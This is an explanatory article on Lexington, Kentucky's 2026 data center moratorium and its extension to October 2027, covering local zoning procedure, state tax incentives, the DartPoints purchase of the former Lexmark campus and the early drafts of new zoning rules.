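# Lexington, Kentucky's data center moratorium and its extension to October 2027

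## Data centers, zoning and how Lexington makes land use rules

On June 9, 2026, the legislature of Lexington, Kentucky, passed a moratorium that temporarily stops the city from accepting, reviewing or approving data center projects. On October 8 it extended the moratorium to October 31, 2027. The moratorium covers permits, development plans and zone changes throughout Fayette County, according to the city's web page for residents, *Data Centers in Lexington* (Lexington-Fayette Urban County Government, 2026). Officials are using the time to work on new zoning rules.

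### What a data center does

A data center is a building, or part of one, that houses computers which store and process data, along with their power and cooling equipment. Computers in data centers do most of the processing and storage when someone opens a web page, backs up a phone or asks a chatbot a question. Kentucky has more than two dozen data centers in operation and many more under consideration, according to Kentucky Association of Counties figures reported in *Lexington council extends data center moratorium* (Czar, 2026) for the public radio station WUKY.

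The computers run day and night, and losing power for a fraction of a second can crash thousands of them at once, so operators install batteries that take over immediately and generators, usually diesel, that start up after them. Nearly all the electricity that goes into a computer chip becomes heat, and a chip that gets too hot slows down or fails, so the computers also need cooling around the clock. Operators cool them with fans and chillers, with liquid piped close to the chips, or by evaporating water. Evaporation tends to use less electricity but more water than chillers that reuse the same water in a closed loop.

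Data centers vary widely in size. A small commercial one might serve a hospital or a bank, or rent out rack space to local firms. It might draw a few hundred kilowatts to a few megawatts, and it can fit on one floor of an office building without the neighbors noticing. (A megawatt, or MW, is a unit of power, used here for how much electricity a data center can draw at one moment.) A hyperscale data center is a very large one, often drawing hundreds of megawatts, which a company usually builds for cloud computing or AI. Planners can easily read floor area off a drawing, but it is only a rough guide to how much power a data center draws, which makes zoning awkward. A hall full of AI chips can draw many times as much power as a hall of the same size full of ordinary servers.

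### What 25 megawatts means in homes

A data center that draws 25 megawatts (MW) continuously uses 219,000 megawatt-hours of electricity a year (25 MW × 8,760 hours).

The average Kentucky household used 1,047 kilowatt-hours a month in 2024, according to *2024 Average Monthly Bill*, a table from the federal Energy Information Administration. That is about 12.6 megawatt-hours a year, so 219,000 megawatt-hours would supply roughly 17,400 homes for a year. Each megawatt of constant demand uses as much electricity as about 700 Kentucky households. A 300 MW hyperscale site running at full capacity would use as much as about 209,000 households, a tenth of the state's residential customers.

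People often make comparisons like this when arguing over data centers, and they are easy to skew. Kentuckians use more electricity at home than most Americans do, so a speaker who wants a bigger number can use the national average of 863 kilowatt-hours a month, which makes 25 MW equivalent to about 21,100 homes. A data center also rarely draws its full capacity every hour of the year, so 17,400 homes is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

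The comparison also uses energy over a whole year, which makes it a fair measure of yearly consumption but a poor measure of the strain on the grid when demand peaks. An average Kentucky home draws about 1.4 kilowatts over the year, but far more on a freezing January morning. On such a morning, 17,400 homes would need much more than 25 MW, while the data center would still need 25 MW.

### Who decides what goes where

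Lexington and Fayette County merged their governments in the 1970s, so a single government makes the land use rules for both downtown office blocks and the surrounding horse farms. The charter of the Lexington-Fayette Urban County Government gives legislative power to the 15-member Urban County Council. Twelve members represent single districts, and voters across the county elect the other three, one of whom serves as vice mayor. District members serve two-year terms and at-large members serve four-year terms, according to Ballotpedia's *Lexington, Kentucky*.

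The mayor signs legislation and can veto it. Czar (2026) reported in *Gorton wins historic third term as Lexington Mayor; city council reshuffles* that Linda Gorton, mayor since 2019, won a third consecutive term in November 2026. Voters filled all 15 council seats on the same day, according to the unofficial count in the Kentucky Secretary of State's *2026 General Election* (2026). The pause therefore runs well past the election, and the council that will have to finish the work differs slightly in membership from the one that voted for the pause.

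Two appointed bodies do much of the detailed work. The Planning Commission reviews land use but can only recommend zoning changes to the council. The code of the Lexington-Fayette Urban County Government gives it 11 members, whom the mayor appoints with the council's approval for staggered four-year terms. At least two-thirds of them must be people who are neither officials nor employees of the city government, according to *Planning Commission 101*, a guide from Fayette Alliance, a local land use advocacy group. The commission has final local authority to approve development plans, which show what will stand where on a site, and to adopt the comprehensive plan, the community's long-range guide to growth.

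The Board of Adjustment decides individual cases. According to the Lexington-Fayette Urban County Government, it grants conditional use permits and variances and hears appeals from decisions by the city's building inspectors and planners. A variance is permission to depart from a dimensional rule, such as a height limit or a required yard width.

### Principal, conditional and prohibited uses

A zoning ordinance divides land into zones and lists the uses allowed in each. A principal use is a main use that the zone permits without special approval. If a data center is a principal use in a zone, an owner there will need building permits and may need a development plan, but nobody votes on whether to allow a data center on that land.

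A conditional use needs case-by-case approval from the Board of Adjustment, which can approve, modify or refuse an application. Before approving one, the board must find that public services such as roads, sewers, utilities and fire protection are adequate for the project or soon will be. It can add its own conditions but cannot waive those set in the ordinance. City inspectors check most conditional use permits at least once a year, and an owner who ignores the conditions can lose the permit. For a use whose effects depend heavily on the site and the equipment, this process gives the city much more control than it has over a principal use.

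The Lexington-Fayette Urban County Government defines a prohibited use as any use that the zone does not list as permitted or conditional, so the city can prohibit a use by leaving it off the list. The Board of Adjustment cannot allow an unlisted use by granting a variance, because variances do not apply to uses. The status of data centers therefore depends largely on one phrase, "computer and data processing centers," which the ordinance has listed as a principal use in several zones. In October the council voted to advance an amendment that would remove the phrase from those lists.

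### Changing the text or changing the map

Lexington can change what an owner may build in two ways. A Zoning Ordinance Text Amendment (ZOTA) changes the ordinance's wording and applies to every property that the wording covers. The Lexington-Fayette Urban County Government's *Current zoning ordinance text amendment applications* lists amendments pending in 2024 on solar energy, short-term rentals and digital billboards. A zone map amendment, or zone change, moves one property to another zone without changing the ordinance's wording.

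Article 6 of the zoning ordinance, as reprinted commercially in Zoneomics' *Lexington City Zoning Code*, sets a legal test for zone changes but no comparable test for text amendments. Before recommending a zone change, the Planning Commission must find that it agrees with the comprehensive plan. If it does not agree, the commission must find either that the existing zone was inappropriate and the new one is appropriate, or that major changes the plan did not anticipate have altered the character of the area. The council then has 90 days to act and needs a majority of its whole membership, eight votes, to override the commission. For a text amendment, Article 6 calls for a written recommendation from the commission.

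The notice requirements also differ. For a zone change, the city posts a notice on the property for 14 days and mails letters to owners within 500 feet, or farther out where the site borders farmland. A text amendment requires one newspaper notice, between seven and 21 days before the commission's hearing. The legal minimum is therefore lower for a text amendment, which can open or close land to a use across the entire county, than for rezoning one lot. This makes some sense, because a text amendment has no single site with neighbors around it.

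### How the council changes the zoning text

Anyone may propose a text amendment. A proposal from the council goes through the steps below, which combine the Lexington-Fayette Urban County Government's published flowchart with the fuller rules in Article 6.

1. The council votes to begin the process, a step known as initiation. This vote changes nothing in the ordinance yet.
2. Planning staff send out notifications to the community.
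3. Staff study the proposal and give a recommendation to the Zoning Committee.
4. The Zoning Committee makes its own recommendation to the full Planning Commission.
5. The Planning Commission holds a public hearing, where staff report and residents may testify and rebut one another. It then votes and forwards its recommendation to the council, within 60 days of initiation on the city's chart.
6. The council holds a public hearing of its own, or goes straight to its legislative readings, or does both.
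7. The council takes a final vote. If the measure passes, the text changes.

The fifth step in the city's chart shows only one result, the commission recommending approval, but Article 6 also allows the commission to recommend disapproval.

The 60 days the commission gets when the council starts a rule change is the shortest deadline in Article 6. The commission has six months for a text amendment from anyone else and 90 days for most zone changes, all counted from the filing of the application. The shorter deadline may be uncomfortable when the subject is as technical as power loads and cooling water. However, the article lets the applicant request or agree to more time, and since the council is the applicant here, it can extend the deadline if it wants to.

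### First and second readings

Legislation in Lexington normally needs two readings, at separate meetings, before it passes. The title and a summary certified by a lawyer can be read aloud instead of the full text.

The Lexington-Fayette Urban County Government's *Legislative process* describes the usual sequence for residents. A council member first refers an item to one of four committees, where it can stay for months or even years. The item then goes to a council work session, where members outside that committee can give their views and the public can comment for the first time. Some items skip the committee and start at the work session. The council holds the first reading up to ten days later, without a vote. The second reading is about a week after that, when the public can comment again and the council formally votes. The gap can be longer, as it was in October, when the data center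 measures that the council left on the ordinary schedule got their second reading on October 22, two weeks after the October 8 meeting.

The gap between the first and second readings gives people time to find out what is about to pass and to object. A majority of members present can still amend a measure at second reading, but a material change requires a new first reading.

The council can go straight to the second reading and final vote if two-thirds of its members agree to suspend the rules, except on taxes, appropriations and other financial matters. Whoever makes the motion must state why the suspension is necessary. If the threshold counts all 15 seats, suspending the rules takes ten votes, so no more than five members can be absent. The council suspended its rules on October 8 to extend the moratorium, by a vote of 11-0.

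Suspending the rules speeds up only the readings. The Lexington-Fayette Urban County Government's *Data Centers in Lexington* lists both the original pause and its extension as council resolutions, which can go from first reading to final vote in one evening. Writing the rules for allowing data centers means changing the zoning text, which takes at least weeks because the newspaper notice and the Planning Commission's hearing have to come first.

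## State tax breaks and the first zoning draft, 2024 to May 2026

Kentucky's legislature passed tax breaks for data centers in 2024 and widened them in 2025. In April and May 2026, consultants working for Lexington's planners drafted zoning rules that would ban all but small data centers in Fayette County.

### The state sales tax exemption

Governor Andy Beshear vetoed House Bill 372, which would have exempted data center equipment and construction materials from state sales tax. He called the bill rushed and wanted wording that would deny the break to projects "certain to fail," according to the trade publication DCD (*Kentucky governor vetoes data center tax break bill*). Legislators then passed a narrower exemption, for equipment only, as part of House Bill 8 in 2024. In the law's *Purposes* section (Kentucky General Assembly, 2024), they declared that attracting data centers was "of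 paramount importance to the economic well-being of the Commonwealth."

At first the exemption applied only in Jefferson County, which includes Louisville. The law firm Stites & Harbison called it "extremely limited" in *Kentucky Tax Incentives for Qualified Data Centers*. Legislators extended it to the whole state a year later through House Bill 775, which began as a short bill about local development areas. A Senate committee added the data center change when it rewrote the bill on March 14, 2025, and both chambers passed it that day, 32-5 in the Senate and 61-23 in the House (*House Bill 775*, Kentucky General Assembly, 2025). By then the bill also dealt with cannabis drinks, farm sales and jet fuel, and one lawmaker called it a "Christmas tree," the Louisville television station WDRB reported. Beshear let it become law on March 27 without signing it.

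The exemption covers servers, software, chillers, generators, batteries and substations, including replacements and upgrades, under the Kentucky General Assembly's *Definitions for KRS 154.20-220 to 154.20-229*. It does not cover electricity, office equipment or building materials. *Kentucky's Data Center Tax Incentive*, a guide for developers from another law firm, FBT Gibbons, describes the exempt items as "essentially everything needed to build and outfit a data center." That is about right for the equipment inside but too broad for the building itself, since building materials aren't exempt. Kentucky's sales tax is 6 percent, so a company saves $6 million on every $100 million of exempt equipment, and saves again whenever it replaces the servers.

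To qualify, a company must invest a minimum amount within five years of preliminary approval. The minimum depends on the county's population and the company's role.

| Company's role | County population | Minimum investment | Longest term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner, operator or tenant | 100,000 or more | $450 million | 50 years |
| Owner, operator or tenant | More than 50,000 but less than 100,000 | $100 million | 25 years, or 50 if the investment reaches $450 million |
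| Owner, operator or tenant | 50,000 or less | $25 million | 25 years, or 50 if the investment reaches $450 million |
| Project organizer | Any | $150 million | 15 years |

A project organizer prepares a site's power, water and security for another company to use. Projects do not qualify if they replace existing Kentucky data centers or take certain other state incentives. New jobs are among the law's stated purposes, but the definition of a qualifying project includes no minimum number.

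Fayette County has well over 100,000 people, so an owner there would have to invest at least $450 million and could keep the exemption for up to 50 years. The definition in the 2025 law uses population brackets and names no counties. The Lexington Times incorrectly reported several times that the law names seven counties, including Fayette. Those seven are the Kentucky counties with more than 100,000 people.

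The Kentucky General Assembly's *Exemption for certain data center equipment* lets a company buy equipment tax-free before it finishes its investment. The Department of Revenue issues a certificate for these purchases once the company signs an agreement with the Kentucky Economic Development Finance Authority. If the company has not made the minimum investment after five years, the General Assembly's *Memorandum of agreement* requires the authority to end the agreement and have the department bill the company for the unpaid tax. The department can add interest. Companies with preliminary approval must also report each year what they bought and how much tax they avoided, and state law does not treat those reports as confidential.

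By May 2026 the state had not approved any qualifying projects, according to the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy (2026), a research group, so the exemption's cost was still unknown. Kentucky's largest utility told regulators in March 2026 that 11 data centers, needing nearly 3,500 megawatts in total, had at least a 50 percent chance of coming to the state, according to The Lexington Times' *As data centers move into Kentucky*. That doesn't show that the tax break attracted them. In August some of the Republicans who had voted for the tax break were reconsidering it, as WUKY reported in *Tax incentives for data centers locating in Kentucky could be reversed* (2026).

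### A plan for Blue Sky

A tax exemption makes equipment cheaper, but a company still needs land where zoning allows a data center. Lexington's planners took up data center zoning through a plan for an aging industrial district.

Blue Sky covers about 303 acres near the junction of Interstate 75 and Athens-Boonesboro Road. Most of it dates from the 1970s and 1980s, and its roughly 150 businesses support more than 1,000 jobs, according to The Lexington Times' *Lexington planning commission reviews Blue Sky industrial area plan*. *UGMP Oct 31 Draft*, a draft of the city's growth plan, lists freight, light manufacturing and construction firms among the businesses.

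Until 2023 Blue Sky lay outside the Urban Service Boundary, which separates Lexington's land for urban growth from the surrounding farmland. That year the Planning Commission chose to include the district in the city's growth area, and in 2024 it recommended a separate plan to look at economic development and additional industrial uses. Eve Miller, a senior city planner, presented the plan's aims and timetable to the commission in *Blue Sky 1.23.25 PC WS Presentation* (Miller, 2025), which contains nothing about data centers.

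The city hired TSW, an Atlanta-based planning and design firm, to lead the work. Its recommendations, summarized in *Blue Sky Works Small Area Plan*, include safer roads, better stormwater management, more reliable infrastructure and "modernizing zoning to support contemporary industrial users." The plan covers 303 acres, but Blue Sky doesn't have its own zoning code, so acting on the zoning recommendation meant changing rules for all of Fayette County. The draft rewrote the county's Wholesale and Warehouse Business (B-4), Light Industrial (I-1) and Heavy Industrial (I-2) zones.

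Data centers were a small part of this rewrite. The consultants wanted to regulate factories by the noise, dust and vibration that reach the neighbors, rather than by what the factories make. They also proposed letting food and drink manufacturers open restaurants on site, and wrote definitions for newer uses such as indoor growing.

Hal Baillie, a city planner working on the project, told commissioners on April 30 that staff were already getting questions about data centers as a main use of land. He worried that the city might "get left behind" if it did not deal with them now, according to The Lexington Times' *As Kentucky chases data centers, a Lexington draft would tell hyperscalers no*.

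### The gap in the old ordinance

Caleb Racicot, the TSW consultant who presented the zoning proposals, told the public radio station WEKU that the ordinance did not define data centers (*Proposed data center regulations part of Lexington development plan*, 2026). It had only the older phrase "computer and data processing centers." Such centers were a principal use in six zoning categories until October 2026, according to *Lexington council advances new data center zoning rules, extends moratorium to 2027* (Czar, 2026).

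The phrase appeared among fairly quiet land uses. In the Economic Development (ED) Zone, it was listed between offices and medical clinics, and in one downtown zone it was listed next to telephone exchanges and radio studios. City planning staff later explained that the wording predated large data centers and that the older computer centers had operated much like professional offices, without much noise or pollution, according to the LEX 18 television report *Lexington planners recommend approval of new data center zoning rules*.

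An owner in one of those zones could argue that a building full of AI servers was a computer and data processing center and so needed no vote by the Board of Adjustment. The downtown zone also permits uses "substantially similar" to those on its list, which gives an owner a second argument. It has no maximum building height or lot coverage. The city could answer that "computer and data processing center" was meant for something closer to an office, but without a definition or size limit to cite, its case would have been weak.

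### What the consultants proposed

Racicot presented the draft at Planning Commission work sessions on April 30 and May 21, 2026. Much of the detail comes from The Lexington Times, an online outlet that uses AI to draft articles from automatic transcripts of city meetings. It misspells Racicot's name throughout, but its account of the basic rules fits what WEKU and LEX 18 later reported.

The draft would ban major data centers, defined as those larger than 50,000 square feet. Minor data centers could go in the B-4 and I-1 zones as a conditional use. For these, Racicot had in mind a University of Kentucky spinoff or a technology company that needed computers on site.

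An applicant for a minor data center would have to submit four plans, covering water use, energy use, noise and the effect on transmission lines. The building would also need a landscaped buffer and a separation of "almost a quarter mile" (a little under 1,320 feet) from neighboring homes. That distance helps explain why the draft allowed data centers in light industrial zones but not in heavy industrial (I-2) zones. Racicot told a commissioner who had asked about I-2 on May 21 that very little I-2 land in the county is far enough from homes, and that its lots tend to be smaller.

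Commissioner Frank Penn could not see why the city was discussing large data centers at all, and asked what one would do for the community. Racicot said the consultants did not consider them appropriate anywhere in Lexington. In May, in response to a question from Penn, Racicot confirmed that the ban applied "countywide" to everything above 50,000 square feet.

The draft may not have achieved that. WEKU described the ban as applying to industrial areas, and the draft rewrote only three zones. Banning major data centers there would not by itself have removed "computer and data processing centers" from the downtown list or the Economic Development list. The city would still have had to delete the old phrase or make clear that the new definitions overrode it.

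The size test had a possible loophole too. According to The Lexington Times' *Lexington planners tighten data-center cap with an equestrian buffer*, a use would count as a data center only if it took up more than half of a site's floor area. This was supposed to spare ordinary offices with server rooms. But read literally, it would also spare a 100,000-square-foot server hall on a site with 250,000 square feet of buildings. (On the consultants' slide the test appears only under minor data centers, so they may not have intended it to work this way.)

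The draft asked for an energy plan but set no limit in megawatts. The Planning Commission added one to its recommendations in July. The draft's zoning limit also does not match the state's tax threshold, which is in dollars. Most $450 million projects would probably be too big for Lexington under the draft, but a small building filled with expensive AI chips might satisfy both.

Water came up late in the April session. Commissioner Molly Davis asked about cooling, and Penn asked about the Royal Springs aquifer, which lies under northern Fayette County and supplies drinking water to Georgetown, in the next county. Miller replied that a wellhead protection committee makes recommendations but there were no written protections yet. The city would therefore have had information about a data center's consumption from the water plan, but no groundwater standard to judge it against.

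### Horse farms and the 1,000-foot buffer

By May 21 the consultants had added a minimum distance of 1,000 feet between any data center and land in the Agricultural Rural zone outside the Urban Service Boundary. This was the main change between the two sessions, and it came from Commissioner Judy Worth, who was concerned about noise from data centers near horse farms. Racicot had told commissioners in April that data centers can be "extremely loud."

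That zone exists to preserve the county's rural character, and horse-related activities are among its principal uses, according to the copy of the code published by Zoneomics. The zone already requires 1,000 feet, the same distance as the consultants' buffer, between commercial composting or an asphalt plant and the nearest home. The consultants' buffer, however, protected the farmland itself, whether or not anyone lived nearby.

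The buffer could have ruled out a lot of land at Blue Sky, which has farmland around it. If the district's 303 acres formed a square with protected farmland on every side, a 1,000-foot strip inside each edge would leave about 61 acres for data centers, or a fifth of the total. The district is not a square, so the actual figure would be different, but the buffer would clearly limit where even minor data centers could go. The required distance from homes could rule out more land.

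### The June 11 hearing

The commission had scheduled its public hearing on the Blue Sky plan for May 28, but planners moved it to June 11 to give commissioners more time on the proposed zoning text. The commission passed the plan that day.

The vote did not change the zoning. Baillie had told commissioners in May that the plan would include the draft text, but that the text would still have to go through the full amendment process before it could be adopted. Miller had expected the city to file that amendment in June. After the vote, planning director Jim Duncan told WEKU that staff were still developing it and had no set time frame.

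On June 9, two days before the hearing, the council passed the moratorium and directed the commission to write data center rules for all of Fayette County. Duncan described the council's request and the consultants' recommendations as separate items that the city would discuss together. The draft that planning staff brought to the commission in July kept the main parts of the consultants' proposal: the 50,000-square-foot threshold, the ban on major data centers and the two zones for minor ones.

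## The purchase of the Lexmark site and the June 2026 moratorium

DartPoints, a data center company based in Dallas, completed its purchase of the former Lexmark data center on May 15, 2026. Two weeks earlier, the consultants had shown the Planning Commission their draft ban on data centers larger than 50,000 square feet. The Lexmark site already had about 81,000 square feet of data center space.

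### The site and the buyer

The campus is at 745 West New Circle Road in north Lexington. It covers 29.5 acres, and its two buildings total about 343,000 square feet, of which the data center takes up a little under a quarter. DartPoints paid $29 million for the campus, according to property records and company officials cited by Czar (2026) in *Lexmark data center sold to Dallas-based company*. The seller was GigaCloud Technology, according to John (2026) in *DartPoints buys Lexington data center campus*, though most local reports describe the site as Lexmark's, after the printer maker that used to own it.

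DartPoints (2026) wrote in a July 29 news release that the campus has housed a data center since the 1990s and that IBM used it until late 2025. Smiley Pete's *DartPoints acquires Lexington data center campus* reports that the sale closed about six and a half months after the property went on the market. That puts the listing around the start of November 2025, roughly when IBM was leaving.

DartPoints mainly sells colocation, which means renting space, power and cooling to customers who bring their own servers, but it also sells cloud services. The company has grown partly by buying competitors, including one with eight data centers in the Carolinas, Ohio and Indiana and another with three in Louisiana. The investment firm NOVA Infrastructure completed a majority investment in DartPoints in April 2025. These details come from Baxtel's trade directory entry *DartPoints*, which lists 11 data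 centers in 10 US markets.

The same entry gives the company's total capacity in 2023 as 20 MW. DartPoints may have added capacity since then, but the first phase it planned in Lexington would draw at least as much power as all its data centers combined could in 2023.

### What DartPoints said it would build

In a May 27 release, DartPoints (2026) announced that it was developing the campus for AI, "hyperscale" and "neo-cloud" customers, as well as ordinary businesses. (Neo-cloud companies rent out computers built for AI.) It listed the site's advantages as an on-site substation, existing data center space, supportive utilities, suitable zoning, and a location between the big network hubs of Chicago, Atlanta and Ashburn, Virginia.

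DartPoints planned for server racks drawing up to 200 kilowatts each. At that maximum, 70 MW would supply only about 350 racks, even if none of the power went to cooling. The existing data hall could probably hold far more racks, so the company could greatly increase its power use without adding floor space.

News reports differ on how much power the site has now and how much DartPoints wants. The 20 to 30 MW figure comes from the May release, where it describes a planned first phase. Czar reported it as what the site "currently supports," while Snyder (2026), in *Data center company plans to expand former Lexmark property*, correctly treated it as a plan. A week later WEKU wrote of an expansion "from 20-30 megawatts to 70," which again makes the first phase sound like existing capacity. Neither of the company's releases gives the amount of power the site can draw today.

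The May release also gives the 70 MW figure, as the campus's long-term potential. WEKU's *Lexington residents pack public hearing on data centers. What are their concerns?* (2026) attributes the 50 MW figure to the company's original long-term plans but names no source. WEKU repeated the figure in August in *Lexington council to hold another public hearing on data centers amid moratorium* (Snyder, 2026). DartPoints may have lowered its target over the summer, but then 50 MW would be the revised plan, not the original one. For the plan announced in May, 70 MW is the figure to use. Running constantly at that level, the campus would use as much electricity in a year as about 49,000 Kentucky homes.

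By late July DartPoints was describing the project quite differently. In the July 29 release, its chief executive, Scott Willis, said, "We are not developing a hyperscale campus." The company presented the work as an update to a long-standing data center, with the same power setup that had served IBM and no new transmission lines. It named hospitals, schools, banks and local governments among its customers. At the Planning Commission's hearing the next day, a lawyer for DartPoints said the company would only renovate the existing facility (Czar, 2026, *Planning Commission recommends tighter restrictions on future data centers in Lexington*).

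The two releases don't strictly contradict each other. A company can rent space to hyperscale customers without building a hyperscale campus, and 70 MW is well below the hundreds of megawatts that the largest sites draw. However, some definitions of hyperscale have much lower thresholds. *Kentucky's two largest cities take action to address concerns* (Niemeyer, 2026) notes that the International Data Corporation, a market research firm, counts a data center as hyperscale if it has at least 5,000 servers and 10,000 square feet. The Lexington data hall has eight times that floor area. DartPoints also neither repeated nor withdrew the 70 MW figure in July, so residents couldn't tell whether the company had scaled back the plan or only described it as smaller.

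In the July release, DartPoints estimated that the finished campus would generate about $2 million a year in property tax. That is about 7 percent of the $29 million purchase price, far more than the normal tax on real estate of that value. The estimate therefore seems to assume that the buildings and equipment will be worth several times what the company paid for the site, which suggests a large investment rather than a light refurbishment.

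### Why the sale needed no public vote

A private land sale needs no council vote, public hearing or notice to neighbors, because zoning controls how land is used and a sale does not change that use. If DartPoints had needed a zone change, the city would have had to post a notice on the property and write to nearby owners, but the company said the campus was "fully zoned for data center use."

That claim is plausible, since the ordinance allowed "computer and data processing centers" in several zones. But District 5 Councilmember Liz Sheehan argued that some of the older computing uses in the ordinance "aren't necessarily modern computing," according to WEKU's *Lexington enacts moratorium on data center development* (2026). The city could have made that argument against a permit application from DartPoints, though the lack of a definition would have weakened it.

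Officials learned of the sale late. DartPoints dated its announcement May 27, 12 days after the closing, but the news spread in Lexington only after June 3, when Haymaker Company, the seller's real estate agency, posted about the sale on social media. LEX 18 drew on that post and DartPoints' release for *Lexmark data center on New Circle Road sells for $29 million*. Two days later, Buczek (2026) reported in *They want even more protections* that some residents were surprised to learn a larger data center was coming.

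"We found out when the public found out," Sheehan said. The Lexington Herald-Leader reported that Mayor Linda Gorton's office also did not know until the sale was complete. DartPoints had mentioned "active engagement" with the utilities and with unnamed "local economic development stakeholders" in its May release, so some people in Lexington may well have known earlier.

### The two resolutions of June 9

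On June 9, Sheehan introduced two resolutions, one to pause data center approvals and one to start writing rules. The council suspended its usual rules to introduce and pass the pause the same day. Members approved both resolutions unanimously and without discussion (lexingtonky.news, *Council temporarily halts data center development in Fayette County*, 2026). At the same meeting, the council adopted the city's $847 million annual budget (James, *Lexington council places moratorium on data centers, passes city budget*, 2026).

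The moratorium stops city staff from doing three things:

1. **Zone changes:** Staff may not accept or process an application to rezone a property if it includes a preliminary development plan that shows a data center as the proposed use.
2. **Development plans:** Staff may not accept or review a development plan for a data center in any zone.
3. **Permits:** Staff may not issue any permit or other approval "necessary to the operation of data centers," whatever the zone.

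The moratorium's wording on zone changes is fairly narrow, so an owner could apply to rezone land for a warehouse and decide on a data center afterward. But the owner would then need a development plan or a permit, and the rest of the moratorium would block both. By refusing to accept applications, the city also avoids starting the deadlines for deciding a zone change, which run from the date of filing. If it accepted applications and only delayed its decisions, those deadlines could expire during the moratorium.

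The permit clause has the widest reach because it covers existing buildings and land that already has the right zoning. It also sets no minimum size, so it would stop a small data center for a local bank as well as a 300 MW campus. All three restrictions apply to what the city does. They do not order anyone to switch off equipment, and they do not prevent a company from buying land, signing up customers or negotiating with a utility.

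The moratorium was to last until October 31, 2026, a little under five months. Sheehan's motion gave two main reasons. Data center activity had increased across Kentucky, but Lexington's zoning ordinance did not define or regulate data centers. The city also needed time to study their effects and amend its ordinances to ensure "the proper integration of these uses" into its zoning. That phrase suggests rules for where data centers could go, but many residents who came to speak that summer wanted a ban.

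Councilmember Emma Curtis, who represents District 4, was blunter. She told Niemeyer that the council had moved faster because constituents "don't want that expansion," referring to the plans for the Lexmark site. Both explanations can be true, but the difference could matter in court, because a city that pauses a whole category of development while it writes rules is generally in a stronger position than one that acts to stop a particular company. If DartPoints sued, it would probably cite Curtis's statement, and the city would cite the motion in its defense.

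The second resolution started the zoning text amendment process by directing the Planning Commission to draft data center rules for the whole county. Sheehan expected the commission to hold its hearing in late July, while the council was on summer recess, and to send the draft back in August.

### Was the city already about to act?

Sheehan presented the pause as a small change to existing plans. She told WEKU that the council was "already on a timeline to have things passed by October," referring to the zoning review that had grown out of the Blue Sky plan. She said the purchase was speeding that up "just a little bit."

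This review very likely began before anyone on the council had heard of the sale. The consultants had presented their draft on April 30, and The Lexington Times had projected a council vote in late summer or early fall. But the schedule was less firm than Sheehan suggested, because planning staff had set no time frame for the draft. The draft also covered only three industrial zones rather than the whole county.

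A review alone would not have stopped DartPoints from applying for permits over the summer, and staff would have had to judge an application under the old ordinance until the council adopted new rules. The moratorium kept the company from getting its approvals before those rules were ready.

### The mayor's position

Gorton backed the moratorium on the day it passed. She said in a statement that data centers "do not produce many jobs" and could raise utility costs for residents, and added, "I support very tight controls." DartPoints did not say in either of its releases how many permanent jobs the campus would have. In July it mentioned opportunities for Kentucky contractors and suppliers, which would come mostly during construction.

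She also refused to support tax credits or other public money for the project. Smiley Pete quoted her as saying "We have informed them" of that, so her office had been in touch with the company by then.

Her refusal would probably affect local incentives more than the state's sales tax exemption. In Fayette County, that exemption requires an investment of at least $450 million, more than 15 times what DartPoints paid for the campus. Filling tens of megawatts of capacity with AI servers could plausibly cost that much, though colocation customers usually buy their own servers.

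### What the pause means for the DartPoints site

DartPoints had not submitted anything to the city when the council voted, Sheehan said, and "any permits would be paused," according to LEX 18's *Lexington City Council unanimously passes a moratorium on new data center approvals*. The following week, WEKU's *Lexington residents speak out against plans for proposed data center* (2026) cited a stronger claim from the Herald-Leader, that DartPoints could not operate the center at all because it had not applied for the necessary city approvals before the moratorium began.

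The moratorium does not order existing data centers to close, so a company that already had its permits and was running servers in Lexington on June 9 could keep running them. But IBM had stopped using the campus in late 2025, and DartPoints was still planning its redevelopment when the council voted. DartPoints would have been restarting operations under new ownership, and Sheehan's comments suggest that the change of owner itself required new permits. Neither she nor the Herald-Leader report, as WEKU relayed it, specified which permits.

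Calling the project a renovation does not exempt it from the moratorium. Installing liquid cooling, generators and new electrical equipment normally requires building, mechanical or electrical permits, even if no walls are moved. If the data center cannot run without that equipment, the permits are "necessary to the operation" of a data center and the city cannot issue them. The city could arguably still issue a permit to repair a leaking roof, which might count as ordinary maintenance, or one to convert the rest of the campus to offices, which would be unrelated to a data center. DartPoints can also continue design work and anything else that doesn't need city approval.

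WEKU asked DartPoints in June how the moratorium would affect its project, but did not report an answer. In the debate over the new rules, the company's lawyer, Jon Woodall, supported a limit on electrical capacity. Local news outlets have reported no later permit application, appeal or lawsuit by the company. It may have judged that helping to shape the rules was more promising than fighting a pause that was due to end in October.

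The council then extended the moratorium, which now covers the site until October 31, 2027, nearly 17 months after the first vote. In May, DartPoints had said it was finalizing "aggressive" opening dates.

New rules could be a bigger problem for DartPoints than the delay. Its existing data hall exceeds both the 50,000-square-foot limit in the first draft and the 40,000-square-foot limit that the Planning Commission later recommended. The planned first phase of 20 to 30 MW could exceed the commission's proposed 25 MW cap, and 70 MW is nearly three times that cap. If the council adopted limits like these, the company could not simply apply for a conditional use permit, because the drafts allow those permits only for smaller data centers.

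DartPoints' best argument might then be the site's history. Zoning law generally lets an owner continue a use that was lawful before the rules changed, but limits how far that use can grow. DartPoints could point to three decades of data center operations on the campus. The city could reply that those operations ended when IBM left, or that a 70 MW campus for AI computing would go well beyond IBM's use of the site. The strength of that reply depends partly on how much power IBM used, which DartPoints has not given in either release.

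## The draft rules and the Planning Commission's changes, June to August 2026

City planning staff published draft data center rules on June 25, 16 days after the council asked for them. On July 30 the Planning Commission made the draft stricter, and in August it sent the amended version to the council.

### What the June draft would have allowed

The 20-page draft banned all data centers from agricultural zones, according to WUKY's *Draft policy would ban any major data centers in Fayette County* (2026). It also banned major data centers, those larger than 50,000 square feet, in every zone. A company could apply for a conditional use permit to build a minor one, but only in the B-4 and I-1 zones. These were largely the consultants' limits from the spring, which staff applied to the whole county.

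Czar (2026) wrote in *Lexington Planning Commission takes up data center proposal* that applicants would have to address noise, water conservation, energy use and the effect on the local power grid. LEX 18 reported that the draft also regulated where operators could place backup generators and how they could run them. The draft required minor data centers to keep a distance from schools and other sensitive places.

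The draft defined data centers in general, the two size classes, and server rooms. Businesses in some business and professional office zones could have a server room without extra approval if it took up no more than 10 percent of the main use's floor area or 2,500 square feet, whichever was greater. A 10,000-square-foot clinic could have a 2,500-square-foot server room, and a 100,000-square-foot office could have one of 10,000 square feet.

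The server room limit also seems to close the loophole in the consultants' version, which counted a use as a data center only if it filled more than half of a site's floor area. Under the limit, a server room in a 250,000-square-foot building could take up at most 25,000 square feet.

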